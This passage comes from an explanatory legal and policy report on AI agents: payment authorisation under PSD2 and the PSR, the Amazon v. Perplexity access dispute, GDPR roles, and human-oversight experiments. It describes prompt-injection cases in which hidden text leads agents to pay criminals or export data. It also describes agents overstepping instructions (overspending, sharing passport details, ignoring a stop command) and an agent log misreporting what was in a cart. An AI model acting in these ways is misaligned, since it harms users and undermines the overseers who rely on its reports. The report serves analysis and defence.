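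Some payments are exempt from SCA, including certain small payments, payments to a payee on the user's trusted list, and remote payments that a provider with low fraud rates assesses as low-risk. The low-risk exemption applies only up to €500, so it could cover a €290 ticket but not Ana's €740 one.

A payer's right to a refund depends heavily on whether the payment was authorised.

| Payment | Payer's position under PSD2 |
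|---|---|
| Unauthorised | Refund by the end of the next business day, if the payer reports it without undue delay and within 13 months; the provider may delay if it suspects the payer of fraud |
| Unauthorised, after the loss, theft or misuse of a card or other payment instrument | The payer may have to bear up to €50 |
| Unauthorised, where the payer acted fraudulently or broke security duties intentionally or through gross negligence | The payer may have to bear the whole loss; without SCA, only if the payer acted fraudulently |
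| Authorised for an exact amount | No general right to a refund from the bank |
| Authorised without an exact amount, initiated by or through the seller, and higher than the payer could reasonably expect | Refund on request within eight weeks, with some exceptions |

The provider has to prove that the payer authenticated the payment. Its record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough to prove that the payer authorised it.

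### When an agent goes beyond its instructions

PSD2 does not directly settle whether a payment is unauthorised when an agent had access to the card but broke its user's instructions. A bank would argue that a customer gives consent in the form agreed with the bank, such as a successful authentication, and that the bank cannot know what the customer typed into another company's chat window. Ana could reply that she consented only to a refundable ticket under €300.

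Lawmakers disputed a similar point during the revision of PSD2. The European Parliament wanted the payer's permission to include an intention based on full knowledge of the amount, recipient and purpose. DIGITALEUROPE's *PSR* (2024), a statement by a technology industry group, warned against this "subjective approach". Parliament's wording would have favoured Ana, who did not know the amount. It would also have required banks to refund payments because of facts they could not see. The bank's argument seems stronger under PSD2 if Ana authenticated the payment herself. It is weaker if her limit was part of the form of consent the bank had accepted, as it could be with a mandate.

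US law on debit cards and bank transfers deals more directly with handing over payment details. Under Regulation E, a transfer generally does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or code to the person who made it, unless the consumer had told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. This rule would make it harder for a user who had saved a card with an agent to claim that the agent's payments were unauthorised. However, the rule refers to a "person", and it is unclear how far that covers software.

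### Whether the new Payment Services Regulation deals with agents

The Payment Services Regulation (PSR) will replace PSD2's rules on authorisation and refunds, but it is not yet law. According to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026), the Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, and Parliament's second reading was still to come. In *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, Sartor and Orban (2026) expected that companies would have to comply in the first half of 2028, provided the regulation appeared in the Official Journal before the end of 2026.

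Agents will come under its general rules on payments. The clearest effect is on merchant-initiated transactions (MITs), which a seller starts under an earlier agreement with the customer, as with a subscription, and which can avoid SCA at the time of each payment. Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, concludes from the Council's text that a purchase does not qualify if the agent makes it at the customer's request. A standing mandate given to the seller itself could still qualify. Ana could thus let one airline charge her card later under agreed terms, but she could not avoid SCA by sending an agent to shop among twenty airlines.

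Other parts of the text could affect agent providers even though they don't mention AI. The compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) makes technical companies liable for direct financial damage, up to the amount of the payment, if they fail to support strong customer authentication. A company that runs the approval screen for an agent might be liable under this rule. The text also excludes from its scope payments made through a commercial agent that has agreed to buy or sell for only the buyer or only the seller. An agent provider might try to use that exclusion to stay outside payment regulation. The European Banking Authority is to issue guidelines on the exclusion.

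The PSR will also require payment companies without adequate fraud prevention to cover customers' losses, according to RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users*. Fraud is harder to deal with when the fraudster deceives the agent and never contacts the customer. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026 by the British security think tank RUSI, argues that regulation has not caught up with this risk. If hidden text on a web page makes an agent pay a criminal, the bank may see a correct login, a familiar device and a payment that looks ordinary.

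### Ana's payment with a €300 mandate

Suppose Ana has signed an open payment mandate with a maximum of €300 and a list of three airlines. The agent chooses the €740 ticket and signs a closed payment mandate for that amount. The wallet compares €740 with €300, returns an error and releases no payment credential. Ana loses no money, whether the agent misread her request or a web page misled it. The list of airlines also prevents a payment to the reseller, but a payment mandate does not stop the agent from sharing her passport details.

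If the wallet failed to make the check and the payment went through, the records would show both the limit and the breach. Ana would have good evidence that she had not authorised €740, particularly if her bank had agreed to accept mandates as a form of consent.

The cap would not have enforced the rest of Ana's instruction. A non-refundable ticket for €290 would pass a check of only the amount and the airline. AP2's standard limits do not cover refundability. They can restrict a purchase to particular item numbers, but that is of little use before the agent has found a flight. Developers can define a new type of limit, but if an airline's software does not recognise it, the airline must refuse the purchase or have Ana return to approve it.

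### Ana's payment with a saved card

Now suppose that Ana has saved her card with the agent and set no cap. The agent enters the card details on the airline's website, and her €300 limit exists only in the chat. What she can recover from her bank depends on how the payment passed authentication:

- **Ana approved it.** The banking app showed €740 and the airline's name, and she confirmed. The payment is almost certainly authorised, and the bank owes her no refund under payment law.
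- **The agent authenticated it.** Ana had given it her password and access to her text messages, so it could enter the bank's code. She can argue that she never consented to €740. The bank can answer that she let the agent use her credentials, or that sharing them was grossly negligent.
- **Nobody authenticated it.** The airline might have wrongly processed the purchase as merchant-initiated. If the payment was unauthorised, Ana bears no loss unless she acted fraudulently. The bank could still argue that she authorised it by giving the agent her card.

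If the bank succeeds with that last argument, the eight-week refund may help her. She never stated an exact amount, and €740 is far more than someone who asked for a ticket under €300 would expect. But the bank can take her earlier spending and her card contract into account, and might argue that the authorisation included the exact price on the airline's checkout page. Contract and liability law determine whether she must keep the ticket and whether the agent provider owes her compensation.

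A spending limit set by the bank would have helped without any new protocol. If Ana had given the agent a virtual card with a €300 limit, the bank would have declined the €740 payment even though it knew nothing about her instruction.

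## Permission from websites and from people whose data is used

Ana can let an agent use her own accounts and money, but she can't decide for the airline whether software may use its website, or for her colleague what happens to the colleague's personal data. US courts have gone furthest in deciding what a website must accept, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI start-up Perplexity.

### The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity

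Perplexity released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, as Google Chrome does, and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Judge Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) explains how the Assistant shops:

1. The user asks it to find an item on Amazon.com.
2. The browser requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it.
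3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers return instructions on how to navigate the site, and the Assistant follows them in the browser.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. But if the user has logged in, the screenshots can show private account information.

Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store, and repeated this afterwards. Its main objection was that the Assistant did not identify itself as an agent. If it had, Amazon could have blocked it. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon also alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to evade it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity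 knowingly changed how the Assistant identified itself.

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, a federal district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The order barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's protected systems. It also required the company to delete customer data its agent had collected from password-protected pages, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity asked the court to require a $1 billion bond from Amazon, but the judge refused, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*.

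The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it in March (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and set it aside on 4 August. Amazon asked the court to reconsider (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026), but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit went back to the district court, because the Ninth Circuit had decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far.

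### The court's reasoning

To win under the CFAA, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or went beyond its authorisation, and obtained information by doing so. It must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The Ninth Circuit examined only whether Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Judge Smith reasoned as follows:

1. Access means entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a folder or database. The Supreme Court had adopted this meaning in *Van Buren v. United States*.
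2. The statute punishes "whoever" gains access. The word covers people and companies but not software, so the Assistant is a tool and the court must ask who used it to enter.
3. Perplexity received screenshots and may have sent instructions to the Assistant. These activities alone do not amount to entering Amazon's servers.
4. The user entered them, with the Assistant's help.
5. The CFAA is primarily a criminal statute, so courts resolve real ambiguity against liability. Amazon's interpretation could also have made ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

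The third step is the most debatable. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that the Assistant acts autonomously and that Perplexity's servers direct it. Amazon has a point, since Safari does not choose which product to open next. The court accepted that the Assistant seems to do more than collect data passively, but did not think this meant that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers.

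The court's reasoning on Californian law is less thorough. The Californian statute also covers a person who causes someone else's computer to be accessed, and a company whose servers work out the next click arguably does so. The court acknowledged that the Californian definition of access might be broader, but concluded in a few sentences that it was still the user who gained access.

The court did not decide whether a customer's permission is enough when the website objects, because it found that Perplexity had probably not accessed anything. The ruling therefore supports users' rights less strongly than the result suggests.

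### Power Ventures and agents in the cloud

An earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), went the other way on similar facts. Power ran a website that displayed a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotion that rewarded users for inviting others, it sent Facebook messages to their friends. The users had agreed to share the promotion, and the court thought Power could at first have taken their consent as permission to use Facebook's computers. But it held Power liable for continuing after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop.

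In both cases, users gave permission, the website refused permission and the company carried on. Judge Smith wrote that the cases differ in several respects but described only one, which was that the earlier court had assumed access without discussing it. The law firm Cooley explains the difference more fully in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. It says Power's own systems caused messages to be transmitted on Facebook without first passing through a user's computer.

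If Cooley is right, much depends on where an agent runs.

| | Power Ventures | Comet's Assistant | Agent on its provider's cloud computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What contacts the website | Power's systems | The user's browser | The provider's computers |
| User's permission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Website's objection | Yes | Yes | Assumed |
| Result under the CFAA | Company liable | Company probably not liable | Undecided, but Power Ventures is the closer precedent |

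ChatGPT's cloud browser belongs in the last column. Providers of such agents face different legal risks from Comet's provider, though a customer may notice little difference between the products. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises AI companies to consider these risks when they design a product, and warns them not to treat the ruling as general permission to get around websites' restrictions.

The court left open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself enters the website. In comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman writes that a provider becomes the legally relevant actor if it crosses a line that is not yet defined. Providers may come closer to that line as agents become more autonomous. If Ana asks for a particular flight, it is natural to say that she used the airline's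 website. If she asks for "a nice weekend away" and the agent visits forty websites she has never heard of, it is harder to say that she used them.

### What a website can still do in the United States

The ruling does not oblige Amazon to serve agents. On 20 September 2026, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent after asking Meta to remove Amazon from the agent (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use that customers had accepted. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to capture customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use stored passwords without seeing them.

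On 21 September, Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin reports that it accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The Ninth Circuit had left room for a contract claim by noting that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray adds two other possible claims, unfair competition and trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property, here the servers).

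*hiQ v. LinkedIn* shows that contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. The Ninth Circuit held that hiQ's collection of data from public LinkedIn profiles was not access without authorisation under the CFAA, but the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. As Ropes & Gray recounts, the case ended in 2022 with an agreed judgment that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

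Amazon may find it harder to bring such a claim against Perplexity. LinkedIn was enforcing an agreement against the company that had broken it, whereas Amazon's message to Muse users refers to terms that its customers accepted. Amazon would have to show that Perplexity was itself bound by such terms, or that it is liable in some other way for its users' breaches. Suing the customers would be legally simpler but bad for business. Goldman nevertheless sees a risk that, if websites add more restrictions to their terms, people may incur liability by sending an agent to a site without first checking whether the site allows it.

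### Whether websites should be able to refuse

Amazon says that businesses should be free to decide whether to deal with an agent. Its spokesperson, quoted by Constantin, compared agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. In its letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) also complained that Comet did not offer to add customers' products to an existing delivery. Amazon criticised Perplexity for claiming broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security.

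The Ninth Circuit found the evidence of harm weak. Amazon's witnesses said the Assistant "may not" choose the best price or delivery method, and its expert described only one security risk involving a shopping site, which was not Amazon's. The court added that an injunction would restrict consumer choice and the development of a new technology.

Defenders of the ruling stress that the customer is doing the shopping. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, argues that users, not Perplexity, operate the Assistant. On this view, a shop that serves Ana should not control which software she uses to read its pages.

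Amazon's complaint about the shopping experience is its least persuasive argument, because a customer who sends an agent has chosen to skip the usual pages. Amazon also sells its own agents, so it has a commercial reason to keep out competitors. Its argument that agents should identify themselves is better, because a website cannot investigate a fault or limit excessive traffic if it doesn't know which visitors are agents. But identification also makes agents easy to block, so a rule that required it without limiting when websites can refuse agents would give websites much of what Amazon sought in court.

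### What EU law offers a website

A website in the EU has several grounds for refusing agents, although lawmakers wrote none of these rules with agents in mind.

Contract is the simplest way for a website to restrict automated data extraction. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice considered a price-comparison site that took flight data from Ryanair's website. Ryanair required visitors to accept terms that prohibited automated extraction for commercial purposes. The Court held that the EU's Database Directive does not prevent such restrictions when neither copyright nor the special database right protects the data. National contract law then determines whether the terms are binding. If a consumer accepted them, a court could also examine whether they are fair.

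The database right protects a company that has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database. Others may not extract a substantial part of the contents, or repeatedly and systematically extract small parts in a way that harms the database's normal use. One fare search by Ana's agent falls far short of infringing this right. A provider whose agents make a million searches a day might infringe it, but only if a court attributes the searches to the provider instead of to a million users. On that point, European courts would face much the same question as the Ninth Circuit.

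Hacking law gives a website less help against an agent that only ignores its terms of service. Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states to punish intentional access to an information system without right, at least when the offender breaches a security measure and the case is not minor. According to a recital, breaking terms of service should not be the sole basis for criminal liability. A provider that deliberately evaded a technical barrier, as Amazon alleges Perplexity did, would be at greater risk. National law can be stricter than the directive.

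In a few areas, EU law does require a business to respect its customer's choice of intermediary:

- Under PSD2, a bank must give authorised payment services access to a customer's online payment account if the customer consents. It can refuse only on limited grounds, such as suspected fraud.
- Under the Digital Markets Act, the largest platforms must give companies authorised by a user continuous access to data that the user provided or generated there. Amazon's marketplace is one of these platforms. An agent could obtain Ana's order history in this way, but the Act does not expressly give it a right to place orders.

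Lawmakers had to create both rights expressly and attached conditions to them. This suggests that a user's permission does not normally bind a website. Competition law could still limit a dominant platform that shuts out other companies' agents to favour its own, depending on the facts.

### Who is responsible for personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most duties on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. These roles do not match those in the AI Act, so a company must determine its role under each law separately.

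When a business uses an agent, the business is normally the controller and the agent provider is its processor, under a written contract. The provider becomes a controller for anything it does for its own purposes, such as training a model on customers' emails.

It is harder to say when the GDPR applies to private use. Article 2(2)(c) exempts individuals who process data for purely personal or household activities, such as Ana's holiday planning. The Court of Justice interprets this exemption narrowly. It refused to apply it to a parish volunteer in Sweden who published information about colleagues on the open internet, and to a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street. The landlord who uploaded forty rental applications to a general assistant would probably fall outside the exemption too, because letting property to strangers for income is not purely personal.

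The exemption protects Ana but not the company that supplies her agent. Recital 18 of the GDPR confirms that the regulation still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household processing. The provider might argue that it is only a processor because Ana decided to book a trip and the software carried out her wishes.

This argument is weak for the passport details and the email. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, regards the choice of who receives data as an essential decision reserved for the controller. Ana chose neither the reseller nor her colleague as a recipient. The agent selected them, but software cannot be a controller. The remaining candidate is the company that designed how the agent finds sellers and decides whom to contact.

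The Court of Justice has held that an organisation can be a joint controller without having access to the data, so the provider does not necessarily escape that role by showing that it knew nothing about either transfer. The law is not settled, but it seems better to treat the provider as controller for steps that the user did not request, because otherwise nobody would have a controller's duties for the agent's decision to share the data.

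### Legal bases other than consent

A controller needs one of six legal bases under Article 6 of the GDPR to process personal data. Consent is one of them, but it often suits agents badly. A user who connects a mailbox rarely knows which messages the agent will open, so their consent is hardly informed. The user also cannot consent on behalf of everyone who has written to them.

Two other bases matter more in her case. A company may process a person's data when this is necessary to perform a contract with that person. It may also do so when this is necessary for its own or someone else's legitimate interests, unless the person's interests or rights outweigh them.

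| What the agent provider does | Most plausible basis | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sends Ana's passport details to the airline | Contract with Ana | The airline must need them for the booking |
| Sends them to the reseller | Contract with Ana | Probably unnecessary if the airline sells the same ticket itself |
| Uses the colleague's address for an email Ana requested | Legitimate interests | Few, if the message is ordinary |
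| Uses it for an email nobody requested | Legitimate interests | Hard to show that the email was necessary |
| Keeps the address in memory for later tasks | Legitimate interests | The colleague would not expect it |

Sharing the passport details is more serious. The Court of Justice requires processing under the contract basis to be objectively indispensable to the service, not merely useful. If the reseller offered the only available ticket, the provider could argue that the transfer met this test. But the agent could have asked Ana first, and she had good reason to expect it to, because a passport number in the wrong hands can lead to identity fraud.

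The transfer might also be a personal data breach, because that term covers unauthorised disclosure. A controller must report a breach to the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The reseller needs its own legal basis for keeping the details and must tell Ana how it uses them.

The colleague's address is personal data even if it is a work address. Ana is free to use it for a private message, and one stray email about a holiday does little harm. But the colleague never agreed to deal with the agent provider and may not know its name. If the provider is a controller, the colleague can ask what data it holds and object to its use. The provider must normally also tell the colleague that it has the address, unless an exception applies, such as when this would take disproportionate effort. A provider with millions of users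 would probably rely on that exception. Its position would be stronger if it deleted other people's data at the end of each task.

### Automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

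In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice extended this protection to some decisions that a person formally makes. A German credit agency calculated scores that banks used to decide on loans. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that ranks CVs if the recruiter simply accepts the top five. Article 22 is less likely to apply if the recruiter reads the applications and can depart from the ranking.

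The rental applicants in the earlier example have the same protection. If the landlord rejects everyone the assistant ranks low, the ranking will probably count as a decision under Article 22. The landlord's permission to the assistant does not affect the applicants' rights.

Article 22 doesn't fit Ana's purchase well. The agent's choice had legal effects for her, since it may have committed her to pay €740. But the article is mainly aimed at decisions that organisations make about people, such as refusing credit, and Ana had asked the agent to choose a flight for her. If the article did apply, the provider would probably invoke the contract exception, and Ana could then demand that a person review the purchase. The review would help her only if the airline agreed to take the ticket back.

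UK law has moved away from the EU rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can make significant automated decisions on a wider range of legal bases, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health information. They must still inform people and let them contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

### Guidance from data protection authorities

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. It sets out early thinking and is not formal guidance. The ICO starts from the position that organisations remain responsible for the personal data their agents process. It warns that companies may define an agent's purpose too broadly, because they cannot predict its tasks, and may give it more data than it needs. Osmond and Jego object that this problem comes from poor access controls, but that is an argument about how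 to fix it. A developer who restricts an agent to one folder is doing what the data protection rules already require.

The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, followed in February 2026 with more practical guidance for organisations that use agents. The guidance treats an agent as a means of processing data, so an organisation cannot shift its responsibility to the software. It also covers in detail the agent's memory, which can carry personal data from one task into another.

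The guidance includes a "rule of 2", an idea that Meta had put forward as a security measure in October 2025. Without human supervision, an agent should have no more than two of these capabilities at the same time:

- processing input from untrusted sources, such as web pages or incoming emails
- accessing sensitive data or systems
- changing something outside itself or communicating with others

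The combination is dangerous because a prompt injection could make the agent find private data and send it to an attacker. If any of the three is missing, the attacker cannot complete the attack.

Ana's agent had all three: it read pages from unknown sellers, held her passport details, and could pay and send emails. To follow the rule, the provider could withhold the passport details from the agent during the search and release them only after Ana had approved the recipient. She would then have seen the reseller's name before it received anything. The provider could also let the agent draft emails but not send them, which would have stopped the message to her colleague.

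The rule would not prevent every mistake. An agent that reads only trusted sources complies even if it can open private files and send emails, and it may still send the wrong file to the wrong person. The rule is also hard for consumer agents to follow, because a task such as booking a trip normally involves unfamiliar websites, personal details and a payment. A provider that offers all of this must therefore ask for the user's approval at some point, and the protection then depends on whether the user checks what they are approving.

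## Human oversight while the agent acts

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk agents but does not require these agents to ask for approval. It leaves the supervision of most other agents to their providers and users. Recent experiments have measured how well people supervise agents.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

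As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar

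A recruiter who supervises a CV-ranking agent might therefore need to be able to see why an applicant ranked low, move the applicant up, and stop the agent before it sends rejections. The list does not require a person to approve every action. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

Older psychological research on aircraft cockpits and control rooms makes the duty on automation bias look weak. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices over-rely on automation, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. A warning in the manual is therefore unlikely to be enough, and the design of the screen and the number of decisions a person has to make matter more.

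Under Article 26, the deployer appoints the overseers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, overseers need competence, training, authority and support, and the deployer follows the provider's instructions when monitoring the system. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that deployers do not have to implement the oversight measures that providers specify. This seems too pessimistic, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use. It also leaves them free to organise how they implement the provider's oversight measures, which presupposes that they implement them, although vague instructions would make the duty vague too.

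*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts, gives a more practical test. An overseer needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. Agents make the second condition hard to meet, because the overseer may see only the final output when the decisive event was an earlier tool call.

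Neither article applies to agents outside the high-risk class, such as Ana's booking agent and ordinary coding agents. Most of the evidence on supervision comes from coding agents. The duties for high-risk agents do not apply yet either, and the European standard on oversight is still a draft.

### Four forms of oversight

| Form | What the person sees | Time to react | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
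| Approval before each action | A description of the next step | No limit; the agent waits | People approve out of habit, or the step looks harmless on its own |
| Approval only for costly or irreversible actions | The same, but less often | No limit; the agent waits | The system sorts a harmful action as harmless |
| Monitoring with power to interrupt | A live view or a running list of steps | Until the next tool call, which may be seconds away | The person looks away or cannot keep up |
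| Review afterwards | The result and a record of the steps | No limit, but the action is complete | Errors look plausible, and some cannot be undone |

Products often combine these forms. A coding agent may ask before it deletes files, show its other steps as it works, and summarize its work at the end.

### Approval before each action

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Each of 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in a test environment, where one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, a decline often called approval fatigue.

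Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in a low figure. The testers also weren't risking their own code. Both are reasons to doubt that the 13.6% figure holds for real work, but they are weaker explanations for the drop over a session.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of such requests. This alone is weak evidence that they approve without checking, since most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that people engage more when asked what the agent should do than when repeatedly asked to approve commands. Some of them may just prefer another plan, though. Approving a plan also does not guarantee that each later action will follow it.

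People without a technical background did better in an experiment by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* They supervised a simulated day of 18 email, travel and shopping actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones. About a third approved an unrequested $25 airport lounge pass, and a similar share let the agent read private messages. Nearly nine in ten approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many may have considered helpful.

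Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what an approval request should contain. They showed each of 80 volunteers one of four displays and collected 960 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
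| Exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information helped, but it more than doubled the time taken. It is uncertain whether rearranging the same facts helped, because the statistical range for the difference includes zero.

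The experiment also tested harms that a reviewer cannot see in a single step. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a careful reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse. Even the best display did not prevent every unsafe approval. When the harm depended on several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the two fullest displays.

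The three experiments are hard to compare directly, but their differences make sense. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, as were more than a third in Yan's, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one unsafe request among many routine commands. Real agents rarely propose anything clearly dangerous, so Anthropic's design is closer to daily work in this respect, and its testers were probably less alert than the participants in the other two studies.

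Some users respond to the burden by switching approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about how agents handled files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had allowed actions to run without asking. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, for example because it showed a short command that ran a script but not what the script did.

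### Approval only for costly or irreversible actions

A travel agent of this kind would search and compare fares freely, then stop before paying. The provider could set which actions trigger a stop with a fixed list, the user could set them with standing rules, or a second AI model could assess each action as it comes up.

Yan tested the last two. In one group, a model assessed all 18 actions, let eight through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants still approved 46% of the unrequested actions, which was no better than the group that had to review every action.

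In the other group, participants set their own rules for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When asked to approve actions they had not requested, they approved two thirds. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison is not fully random, but people who set rules clearly still had to decide case by case.

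Anthropic's automated check goes further and blocks actions that it classes as dangerous. In the company's experiment, it stopped 89% of the commands. Human testers caught only six that it missed, so adding a person to the check would have helped in fewer than 1% of cases. In a separate test with specially designed attacks, the improved check still missed 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

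A provider of a high-risk agent could use such a check to reduce the number of requests, but not as the only safeguard, because Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons.

### Monitoring and interruption

As users gain experience, they tend to move from approving an agent's actions towards monitoring them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts until the agent finishes, asks something or is stopped.

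Anthropic infers that experienced users still supervise the agent, only differently. This is plausible, but the interruptions are weaker evidence about safety because none of the common reasons for them was specifically to prevent harm. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

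The agent can also stop by itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In over a third of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. Such questions take little of the user's attention, but they depend on the agent detecting its own uncertainty, so one that has misread "refundable" may not ask.

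Monitoring demands sustained attention. Half of Claude Code's turns ended within about 45 seconds, but the longest lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that how closely they watched depended on how risky a task felt, how much they trusted the agent, how much time they had and how tired they were. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people watched an agent use websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes and hidden fees. Supervision helped avoid the traps but increased people's mental load and narrowed their attention to part of the screen.

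Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that a stop function has limits because an agent that has placed an order or made a payment may have no safe state to return to. They are right that stopping an agent does not undo its actions, but Article 14 asks for a halt in a safe state, which for a purchasing agent could simply mean making no further tool calls. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that a kill switch needs triggers that someone has foreseen. This is more of a problem for automatic switches than for a button that a person can press at any time, provided the person notices the fault.

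The stop button must also act on the software that executes the tool calls. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Her instructions were only text for the model to process, and no other software enforced them.

### Review afterwards

Reviewing an agent's work afterward removes the time pressure, but it does not make errors easy to see. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, participants working with the agent got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In one attempt at a simpler task, the participant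 believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to a shopping cart, but the cart held only two.

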